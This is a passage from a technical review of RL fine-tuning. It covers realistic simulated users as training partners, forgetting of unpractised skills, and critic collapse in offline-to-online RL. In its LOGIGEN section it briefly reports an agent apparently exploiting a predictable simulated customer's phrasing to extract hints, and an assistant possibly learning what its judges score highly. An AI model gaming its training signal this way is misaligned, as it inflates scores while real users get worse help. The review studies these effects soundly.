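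In the main test, Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each of 283 people a type of writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn, two unnamed assistants replied side by side, and the person picked the better reply.

People preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the starting assistant 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). They also preferred the fitted-simulator assistant to the one trained with the plain role-player, by 57.3% to 42.7%. The plain role-player assistant, described earlier, won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant, which is too close to even to show a gain or a loss.

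Suh and colleagues didn't test the other two role-players with people. They did compare all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult real conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply. They also had each assistant talk to simulated users that it hadn't trained with, including a second fitted simulator based on newer conversations. The judges' scores for these conversations are on a scale of 100:

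| Training partner | WildBench wins against the starting assistant | Score with plain role-player | Score with fitted simulator | Score with second fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| With real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| With personas too | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
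| Fitted simulator | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants would have looked about equally good if they had been tested only with the plain role-player. Tests with the fitted simulators showed large differences between them and put them in the same order as WildBench. Real opening messages and personas helped, but less than training on what people had written throughout a conversation.

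The assistant trained with the plain role-player gained 20 points with that partner and 12 with the fitted simulator, which was unfamiliar to it, but people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the same two judges scored both the training and the tests with simulated users, so the assistant may have learned what those judges score highly. On WildBench, which used different judges, the gain was small. Testing with a second simulated user may therefore reveal only part of an overestimate.

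The choice of training partner also mattered more in longer conversations. Suh and colleagues used the fitted simulator as the user to test the assistant trained with it and the one trained with real opening messages. Both scored lower in longer conversations, but the second assistant's score fell much faster. It had practised only with orderly follow-up messages, and the fitted simulator's were less orderly.

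The benefit of a realistic partner depended on the task. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' criteria. The difference was not significant in maths or coding. Unlike the correctness of a maths answer, the quality of a story depends on what the user wants.

Using a larger model made the fitted simulator a better practice partner, but it did not significantly improve the role-player. Assistants trained with fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the starting assistant on WildBench 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. When the team switched the role-player with personas to newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained with it won 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, not significantly different from the original 61.3%. Suh and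 colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a person, while training on human messages lets a larger model capture more of what people do.

They also tried RL with no simulated user. The assistant received the beginning of a real conversation, wrote one reply and got a score for it. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning 57.3–63.0% of the comparisons, and roughly tied with the one trained with the fitted simulator. The benchmark favours this method because it also asks for a single reply to a real conversation. Even so, the result suggests that practising whole conversations with an unrealistic partner can be worse than practising single replies to real people.

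All these results come from small assistants in open-ended conversation, and the human study covered only writing. The results don't show how much the simulated user matters when a much stronger agent has to change records with tools.

### A customer who is too predictable

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied how predictable the simulated customer was when training an agent to use tools. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at one of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. If a model at temperature 1 picks one word 60% of the time and another 40%, it picks the first about 98% of the time at temperature 0.1.

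The agent trained with the predictable customer, at temperature 0.1, learned faster and reached a higher training reward. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the tests, the agent's performance stayed high throughout training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent's performance on retail tasks peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the customer at temperature 1 earned less reward in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 remained stable or improved, and it eventually did better than the other agent.

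Zeng and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the agent exploits the customer's predictable phrasing, for example by asking questions that reliably draw out extra hints. Narrow practice could also explain it, since an agent that has heard few kinds of reply may not cope with others. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measures the decline from the agent's peak, not from its starting point, and uses GPT-4.1 instead of a real customer. It does show that the partner that yields higher training reward can produce the worse agent.

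In the main LOGIGEN experiments, RL with the more varied customer raised success on τ²-Bench from 53.5% to 71.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 62.7% to 79.5% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Both models had first gone through a short supervised stage on about 3,000 recorded attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so the gains may partly come from the models' familiarity with that one partner. A copy of the smaller model trained on 20,000 recorded attempts without RL did about as well, reaching 72.1%.

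### Building better partners

Raising the temperature varies what a simulated customer says, but it doesn't add behaviour that the language model never produces. Phan and colleagues tried to add such behaviour with MIMESIS, a simulated user with 9 billion parameters. They trained it on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they had sent their messages. They then used RL to teach it 13 habits they had identified in real conversations, such as keeping requirements hidden, gradually changing the goal and refusing to answer clarifying questions.

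To test MIMESIS as a practice partner, the team trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5, then evaluated both agents with nine other simulated users across eight environments. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with every one of the nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

Phan and colleagues also used the simulated user's private thoughts as feedback. After a conversation, another model reads what the simulated user thought of each reply and writes a short note on how to improve it. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates every word of the original reply. Let Δ be the log-probability of a word with the note minus its log-probability without it. Training reinforces the word with weight

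g = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β controls how strongly the note matters. With β = 1, a word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of about 0.67, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.33. Added to ordinary RL with MIMESIS, this raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. The agent doesn't need the notes once training is over.

The comparison shows that MIMESIS was a better practice partner than GPT-5.5. But it includes no score for the agent before RL, so it doesn't show whether training with GPT-5.5 helped the agent less or made it worse. The tests also involved no real users. Success with nine simulated users is encouraging but not conclusive, because the assistant in Suh and colleagues' experiment improved with unfamiliar simulated users but not with people.

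*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) varies an existing simulated user by changing its instructions. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas, and a scoring system keeps the versions whose conversations look human and cover a wide range of human behaviour. The resulting instructions are specific. For example, a simulated user might be told to answer only one requested detail at a time or to leave the order number out of the first message. In a blind test, people judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated user.

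Agents trained on conversations with these personas also did somewhat better with real people. In 239 live chats with 36 people, an agent trained partly on the persona conversations succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on conversations with the standard simulated user. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. If the chats were split about evenly, the 7-point difference in success could easily be due to chance. Both agents learned by imitating successful conversations rather than by RL, so the experiment doesn't test whether RL would find weaknesses in the new personas.

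Human data helps most when it comes from the same kind of task. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other teams had trained to imitate people or play characters, and none was closer to real customers than the best general-purpose models. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complicated role instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator, which they trained on open-ended chats, to have the same problem with the thousands of words of instructions that a simulated customer receives in τ-bench.

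Like a world model, even a well-fitted simulated user can become less accurate as RL changes the policy. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the new assistant's replies may become unlike any in those records. They suggest two remedies that are also used with world models. The first is to simulate only a few turns from a real conversation, which limits the errors, but the assistant may not learn to ask questions whose benefits come much later. The second is to retrain the simulated user on people's conversations with the updated assistant. This requires some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid, though occasional rounds may be enough.

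## Forgetting skills that early training does not exercise

RL can make a policy worse even in a simulator that is completely accurate, including about the customers. RL adjusts a network's weights to suit the situations the policy currently encounters. The same weights determine what the policy does in other situations, so the policy can lose a skill it isn't practicing while it improves at another.

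While a policy is still learning to open a drawer, it can lose skill in later parts of the same task, such as lifting a cup out, and in other tasks, such as folding towels. If it trains only on simulated camera images, it can also lose skill with real ones.

### Two situations that share a weight

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, use a tiny game to show how this happens. An agent walks right along a corridor to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. Its only input, o, is −c on the way out and +c on the way home. It steps right with probability

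p = σ(wo + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weight b pushes the agent in the same direction on both walks, while w pushes it in opposite directions.

Suppose the agent started with both weights at zero and has learned only the walk home, on which it now steps left 95% of the time. RL then teaches it the way out until it steps right 95% of the time there. If it gets no practice on the walk home in the meantime, the result depends on how strong the input is:

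| Input strength c | Correct steps on the walk home before RL | Correct steps on the walk home after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 53% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 97% |

When the input is weak, the agent learns the walk home mostly through b, and RL on the way out reverses b. When the input is strong, the agent relies more on w, and learning one walk even helps with the other. Wołczyk and colleagues trained such agents and also found that weaker inputs led to more forgetting. A longer corridor also increased forgetting, because the agent rarely reached the apple early in training and so rarely practised the walk home.

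The model can represent both skills at once. With c = 0.5, the weights w = −6 and b = 0 give 95% correct steps in both directions. The agent forgets because of the order in which it practises them.

Further training doesn't always repair the damage. In another example from Wołczyk and colleagues, a single weight θ controls an agent's behaviour in two rooms. The agent leaves the starting room with probability θ and stays in the second room with probability 2|θ − 0.5|. It earns 1 point for each step in which it enters or stays in the second room, and loses 1 point for leaving it. At θ = 0 the agent never leaves the starting room, although it would stay in the second room forever if it got there. At θ = 1 it goes straight to the second room and stays, for a return of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

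RL that starts at θ = 0 and follows the gradient never reaches this policy. Raising θ gets the agent into the second room more often but also makes it more likely to leave. Training stops at θ = 0.11, with a return of 2.2, because any small change in θ lowers the return.

### Near and distant states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a task into close ones, which the agent visits often from the start, and far ones, which it can reach only through the close ones. In a video game, the first level is close and later levels are far. Early in RL, the agent trains almost only in close states, and its skill in far states can decay before it reaches them.

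The paper describes two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the policy's earlier training covered the far states but not the close ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do the whole task. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states. As RL corrects its flaws in the close states, its skill in the far ones fades. The imperfect cloning gap is the more likely of the two after ordinary imitation of complete demonstrations.

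The team demonstrated a state coverage gap with a simulated robot arm that could pick up and place an object but couldn't open a drawer. Its new task was to do both, starting with the drawer. With plain RL, the arm quickly forgot how to handle objects, before it had learned to open the drawer, and had trouble relearning this skill. When training also included rehearsal of the old behaviour, the arm kept much more of the skill and still learned to open the drawer.

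### Plain RL in two games and a robot task

The largest loss was in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded steps, and it scored 5,218 points on average. Plain RL reduced its score to 647, below the 776 of an agent trained by RL from scratch. RL with the best of several protections against forgetting raised the score to 10,588.

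Wołczyk and colleagues tested skill in a distant state directly by having AutoAscend play until it reached level 4 and then letting the trained agent take over. Plain RL quickly lowered the agent's performance there. But forgetting distant levels probably doesn't explain the whole fall in score. The starting policy rarely left the first level, so much of its score probably came from there, and plain RL destroyed that too. The plain run also kept a small bonus for random behaviour that the protected runs dropped, which may have contributed to the fall.

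In one experiment, an agent was first trained to play the platform game Montezuma's Revenge only from Room 7 onward, then trained with RL on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level.

The robot task had four stages: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. The starting policy had mastered only the last two. Plain RL from this policy performed almost the same as RL from scratch. When RL included rehearsal of the old skills, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

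Two variations support the explanation that the order of practice caused the forgetting. The robot did not forget the stages it already knew when they came first. When they came last, each new stage added before them reduced the benefit of knowing them. The team measured this benefit on a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch and 1 means succeeding from the beginning. For the peg, plain RL scored 0.28 with one new stage before the known ones and 0.03 with four. With rehearsal, the score stayed above 0.9.

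### Complete and narrow simulators

The team tested each agent in the same environment where it had trained, so the simulator gap was zero for every policy in all three environments. Simulator error therefore cannot explain the losses. A perfect simulator gives correct feedback on whatever the policy does, but only in situations the policy reaches.

In a perfect and complete simulator, this kind of forgetting at least shows up in the training score. A narrow simulator can hide it. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer and lift out a cup, and RL improves its opening while its lifting decays:

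| | Opens drawer | Lifts cup from an open drawer | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| After some RL | 90% | 10% | 9% |

If the simulator covered the whole task, measured success would fall from 18% to 9%. The drawer now opens in most attempts, so the robot would start to practise lifting again, and further training could restore the skill. But if each simulated attempt ends when the drawer opens, the robot never practises lifting again. The training score rises from 20% to 90%, and nothing in the training run shows that real performance has halved.

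Starting some simulated attempts with the drawer already open would give the robot this practice from the beginning.

### Other tasks and larger models

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning in Large-Scale Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes forgetting as a central failure of RL fine-tuning, especially when the RL task exercises only a narrow set of the model's skills. It cites VPT, a model that learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing it. Without a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting policy, VPT improved at first under RL and then collapsed.

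For large robot models, though, the picture has changed. Wołczyk and colleagues had not studied models with more than a billion parameters, or methods that train only a small part of a network. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, did both. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, on one simulated task after another, with no rehearsal of earlier tasks. They used GRPO together with LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction to it:

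W = W₀ + BA

Here B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀.

The model forgot almost nothing, and it even improved on tasks that it never practised during RL. Hu and colleagues then removed LoRA in one experiment and replaced the model with a network of 12 million parameters in another:

| Version | Success on practised tasks | Average loss on earlier tasks | Success on unpractised tasks before RL | After RL |
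|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| Large model without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 points | 51.5% | 0% |
| Small network | 13.1% | 11.4 points | 56.2% | 0% |

The two altered versions also did badly on the tasks they were trained on, so some of their decline may come from training that failed in general.

To find out why size helped, Hu and colleagues measured how much a new task interferes with old ones:

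E = Σ fᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²

For each weight i, fᵢ estimates how sensitive performance on the old tasks is to that weight, and gᵢ is the change the new task requires. If the new task mostly changes weights that hardly affect the old tasks, E is close to zero. E averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small network. The comparison is approximate because the team scaled f separately for each network.

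These results are good evidence about skill in other tasks, but weaker evidence about later parts of the same task. The large model already succeeded in 57% of attempts at the practised tasks before RL, so it could practise every part of them from the start, whereas Wołczyk's robot began its four-stage task with no skill in the first two stages. Size alone may not help with such a task. Wołczyk and colleagues found no clear link between size and forgetting in networks with two to four layers and 256 to 1,024 units per layer, though all of these networks were tiny by current standards.

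Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy, measured by KL divergence on the new task, and that RL tends to move it less than further supervised training does.

### Real inputs after simulated training

A robot can practise its whole task in simulation and still lose skill with real camera images, because it sees none during RL. Shi and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 to pick up an object and place it in a bowl. Their full method kept training the model on real demonstrations during RL in the simulator, and the robot succeeded in 81.3% of real attempts. Without these demonstrations in the RL stage, the success rate on the real robot dropped substantially.

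A policy trained without real demonstrations in either stage succeeded in only 6.3% of real attempts. It had no skill with real images to forget, so its result shows how little it learned about them in simulation. The policy trained without real data only during RL is a better test of forgetting. But it was compared with the full method, so the result doesn't establish that RL without real data made the robot worse than it was after supervised training.

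When the real demonstrations were kept in training, RL in the same imperfect simulator raised average real-world success over four tasks from 40.0% to 64.0% for OpenVLA and from 45.9% to 66.1% for π0.5.

Practising a task with even slightly altered inputs can make a model forget the original version. Wołczyk and colleagues took a robot that already knew two tasks and had it practise them with a constant added to every sensor reading before it returned to the originals. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting of the original tasks, adding 0.1 caused some, and adding 1 erased the skill completely. These sizes don't carry over to camera images, because the robot worked from numerical readings.

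### When old value estimates meet new behaviour

A policy can also collapse at the start of RL for a different reason. Many RL algorithms use a critic to estimate each action's value, meaning the return that will follow it, and then make high-value actions more likely. In offline RL, the critic and policy first learn from recorded actions and rewards. The recordings don't show what other actions would have led to, so many offline methods deliberately give those actions low values.

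Once the policy acts for itself, it soon tries something that isn't in the recordings. The critic updates the value of each action towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's value for the next action. Suppose a robot's current action deserves a value of 8, but the next action is unfamiliar and the critic values it at only 2. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the update pulls the value of the current action towards 1.98. The action before that then gets a low value too. The policy moves away from actions that were working, and by the time the values recover, it may no longer know how to do the task.

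Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this a downward spiral in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. They tested three offline RL methods on a simulated kitchen task and discarded the recorded data when the policy began to act. Success with CQL and IQL fell to almost zero and never recovered. Success with CalQL, which adjusts the scale of its values in advance, also dropped, then returned to about its starting level but didn't rise further.

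The critic's error on the recorded data grew while its error on new experience stayed small, so a developer who checked only the error on new experience would have missed the problem. Zhou and colleagues distinguish "unlearning", an early drop in performance that training may reverse, from "forgetting", damage so severe that recovery is nearly impossible.

This collapse differs from the decay of unpractised skills because it comes from wrong feedback about situations that the policy is practising. It also requires a critic trained on earlier data, and GRPO has no critic. It is unlikely to explain the losses in NetHack, because Wołczyk and colleagues trained the value estimate for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before RL changed the policy.

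### A warm start

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), first runs the policy for 5,000 steps without updating it. This gives the critic data on what the policy's own behaviour leads to. Ordinary RL then begins, without the deliberately low values or the original recorded data.

WSRL clearly did better than earlier methods that also discarded the recorded data, and matched or beat methods that kept the data. Without the warm-up, results were worse or much more variable. Starting with 5,000 recorded steps worked less well than starting with 5,000 new ones, so the critic seems to need experience that matches the current policy. WSRL's performance still dropped at first but recovered quickly.

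The team also tried WSRL on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into matching holes. Success rose from 13 of 20 attempts to 20 of 20, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement took 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. SERL, a method that learned from scratch with access to the recorded data, failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes of training.

*ExT* (2025) applies the same idea to excavator policies in a simulator, first training the critic on 100 steps of the pretrained policy's behaviour. It also uses very small policy updates and a KL penalty, so its results don't isolate the effect of training the critic first.

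A warm-up doesn't prevent all forgetting. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) studied methods that keep an imitation term during RL to hold the policy near the recorded behaviour. Once the recorded data is gone, the term can only train the policy to imitate the agent's own recent actions. This erases the original behaviour the term was meant to preserve, and the agent tries fewer kinds of action. Making the term ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent this.

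A warm-up of 25,000 steps kept success from falling to near zero, but switching off the imitation term and freezing the original behaviour model worked much better. The critic kept learning and chose among the actions that the frozen model proposed. Final success depended on how long imitation continued:

| Imitation stops after | Moving two cubes | Ant-shaped robot playing football |
|---|---|---|
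| 0 steps | 85% | 71% |
| 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never (1 million steps) | 40% | 19% |

Freezing helped only when the model could represent several good actions for the same situation. A simpler model that centred its proposals on a single action collapsed.

### Preserving the policy or the data

WSRL discards the recorded data and relies on the pretrained policy. Other methods keep the data and rely less on the policy, and some reset the network to random weights. Each approach does much worse than the other on some tasks. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple rule for choosing between them, which is to preserve whichever has the higher average return, the pretrained policy or the recorded attempts.

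This gives three regimes. In the Superior regime, the policy is clearly better than its data, as often happens after offline RL on mediocre recordings. RL should then stay close to the policy. In the Inferior regime, the policy is clearly worse than its data, which is common when the recordings are nearly perfect but the task rewards only complete success. RL should then keep training on the recordings. In the Comparable regime, the two are about equal, so the choice should matter little.

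Li and colleagues tested the rule in 63 combinations of task, data and pretraining method. In each, they compared the best method that preserved the policy with the best method that preserved the data:

| Regime | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Preserving the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior (32 cases) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparable (8 cases) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Inferior (23 cases) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

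The rule was right in 45 cases, or 71%, and predicted the wrong side in only 3. Always predicting a win for preserving the policy would have been right in 27. The rule was least accurate in the Comparable regime, but most of the differences there were small.

The critic's errors help explain when a warm start is enough. In a typical Superior case with a warm-up, the critic's error on the recorded data rose early in RL, but its value estimates for that data stayed stable. In a typical Inferior case, the error was about ten times as large and the estimates diverged. In 13 of the 23 Inferior cases, training on the recorded data worked better after fully resetting the network, so some of the pretrained policies were barely worth keeping.

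In *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*, Li and colleagues suggest that language models often fall in the Superior or Comparable regime because a strong model can match its supervised examples. This would explain why developers often drop those examples during RL and use a KL penalty instead. Robot policies and models that tackle hard reasoning problems often fall in the Inferior regime. Shi and colleagues' robots fit the Inferior regime because every demonstration succeeded, but the supervised policies failed in more than half of real attempts. Keeping the demonstrations in training helped, as the rule predicts.

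All 63 tests ran RL in the environment that the recordings came from. When RL runs in a simulator, the comparison has to use returns measured in the real world, because a policy that works well there can fail in simulation. Fei and colleagues' carrot-placing policy, for example, succeeded in about half of its real attempts before RL but almost always failed in the simulator. A developer who checked only the simulated score might reset the network and erase its skill at handling real inputs, which training in the simulator could not restore.

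## Why RL often forgets less than further supervised training

RL can destroy skills a model already has, as the collapse in NetHack shows. But in most direct comparisons, teaching a model something new through further supervised training destroys more of its old skills than RL does.

Shenfeld and colleagues made this comparison in *RL's Razor*. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. Some copies learned by imitating correct answers, which for maths and chemistry came from stronger models. Others trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no KL penalty. The team then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

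More aggressive training tends to teach a model more but also erase more of what it knew, so comparing one RL run with one supervised run would show little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared how well each method preserved old skills at the same level of new skill. As the new skill improved, the old ones barely changed with RL but fell substantially with supervised training. In maths, even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp loss of old skills.

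The same pattern appeared when OpenVLA learned to pick up a can and was tested on an old skill, opening and closing drawers. Training and testing took place in one simulator, so this result doesn't show how the skills would transfer to a real arm.

### The KL law of forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough for hundreds of training runs. A network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The network had earlier been trained to recognise pictures of clothing as well, but it received no further training on them.

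Forgetting closely followed the average KL divergence D(π₀, π) from the original policy π₀ to the trained policy π on the new task's inputs. RL and supervised training fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. In the digit task, the size of the weight changes explained only 34–58%, depending on the measure.

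Two further tests support the idea that the distance matters more than the algorithm. In the digit task, the team worked out which correct labels would change the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other test, supervised training on answers from an RL-trained model preserved as much old skill as RL did.

### Three successful ways to open a drawer

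The explanation for RL's advantage has four premises:

1. Many different policies can solve the new task.
2. RL trains on the policy's own attempts, so it strengthens successful behaviour that the policy already shows.
3. RL therefore tends to stop at a successful policy near the original one, while supervised training moves towards whatever the demonstrations contain.
4. A policy that has moved less on the new task forgets less elsewhere.

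Suppose a robot can open a drawer with a careful pull, a quick pull or a hook over the top edge. All three always work in the simulator, while pushing always fails. Here are three policies that succeed equally often:

| Policy | Careful pull | Quick pull | Hook | Push | Success | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Same mix, fewer pushes | 62% | 31% | 6% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
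| Mostly careful pulls | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 1.15 |
| Mostly hooks | 1% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 99% | 3.21 |

If the demonstrator always hooks the drawer, supervised training moves the policy towards hooking it too. During RL, the policy rarely uses a hook, so training mostly strengthens the two pulling actions.

No policy with 99% success can be nearer than the one that keeps the original mix. When the success rate rises from s to t, the divergence must be at least

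s ln(s/t) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−t))

which is 0.43 for a rise from 80% to 99%.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of RL reaches the successful policy nearest to the starting policy. This form of RL repeatedly discards failed attempts and refits the policy to the successful ones. The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, which the policies of neural networks generally don't.

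Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this result. If the drawer policy has one adjustable weight per action, following the average gradient to 99% success leaves it with about 82% careful pulls, 15% quick pulls and 2% hooks. This happens because the weights of common successful actions grow faster than those of rare ones. The divergence is then about 0.52, still close to the minimum.

### Fresh data and short distances

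Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They taught each model to follow detailed instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or combine given numbers into a target number (Countdown). The old skills they tested included maths and the handling of unsafe requests. For supervised training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers. These are the changes in percentage points for the two larger models:

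| Model and new skill | Supervised: new skill | Supervised: old skills | RL: new skill | RL: old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

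Chen and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, taught the models less but usually preserved old skills just as well. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues support the same explanation. RL kept its advantage when it learned only from correct answers, and adding wrong answers to training on fixed data didn't help.

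The two explanations are largely compatible, since on-policy data could be the reason the policy stays close. But one of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that aiming at the nearest successful policy isn't enough to prevent forgetting. They collected a model's own correct answers once, before training, and then trained the model to imitate them. In theory, the target of this training is exactly the "same mix" policy. Yet on Countdown, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 25.3 points on old skills when trained this way and none when trained with RL. Its divergence from the original model was 797, compared with 71 after RL.

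Further supervised training may cause more forgetting because repeated training on a fixed set teaches the model to reproduce those particular answers. When Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. This suggests that training on newly generated answers reduces forgetting, even when they come from a slightly earlier version of the model.

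The same study found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. After MMLU training, the small Llama lost 34.6 points with its own answers and 28.9 with the larger model's, even though the larger model's answers caused more divergence (48 against 39).

### Skills that ordinary benchmarks miss

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of old skills. They trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data. They then used 28 benchmarks to measure what the models could do, how they behaved by default and how reliably they followed instructions. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

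Supervised training caused the most forgetting in a comparison under matched conditions. Average scores fell by 12.7% after supervised training and by 2.7% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better of two recorded answers, so on-policy data can't explain its low forgetting. Thede and colleagues suggest that DPO forgets less because its built-in comparison with the original model discourages large changes.

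The results for GRPO are mixed. Training three medium-sized models on about 41,000 legal examples with a learned reward lowered their scores by about 4% on average, close to the result for DPO, but the Llama model lost more of its ability to follow instructions and produce the required format. An agent with that weakness could fail because the software can't parse its tool calls, even if its legal knowledge is intact.

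### Replications and disagreements

The robot experiments by Hu and colleagues show an even larger difference between the methods. When they replaced RL with supervised training, the average drop in performance on earlier tasks rose from almost nothing to 78.7 points, and success on tasks the robot never practised fell from 51.5% to 1.1%. But RL without LoRA also caused heavy forgetting, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent it.

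The gap between the methods also depends on the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. Gemma forgot much more than the smaller Qwen, presumably because the answers were less like its own. The smaller Qwen also beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside the training task. Both results fit the idea that distance affects forgetting.

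Other studies give mixed evidence on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as divergence grew during maths training, though larger models lost less. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation between divergence and forgetting was moderately positive on one dataset but often negative on another. Each correlation was based on only six trained models, so the negative ones are weak evidence against the law.

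Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied RL after supervised training, the order most relevant here. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer science questions and identified which attention heads (small components that move information between words) it used for the task. The model still used about 52% of its original heads after supervised training and 68% after RL was added. It also kept more old skill after RL, even though it diverged further from the original model. The researchers measured that divergence on old tasks, so they didn't test Shenfeld and colleagues' law directly, but their result suggests that a model can change its answers considerably without losing the underlying skill.

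### The argument in a weak simulator

These experiments compare training methods in environments that score the new task correctly. A weak simulator can undermine each premise in a different way.

A successful policy may exist near the original in reality but not in the simulator. Suppose the simulator ends each attempt too early for a careful pull to finish. The original drawer policy then succeeds in only 30% of simulated attempts, and the nearest policy with 99% success uses a quick pull in 82% of attempts and a hook in most of the others. That policy's divergence from the original is 2.6 instead of 0.43. RL can reach it gradually, learning only from its own attempts, and still lose the careful pull.

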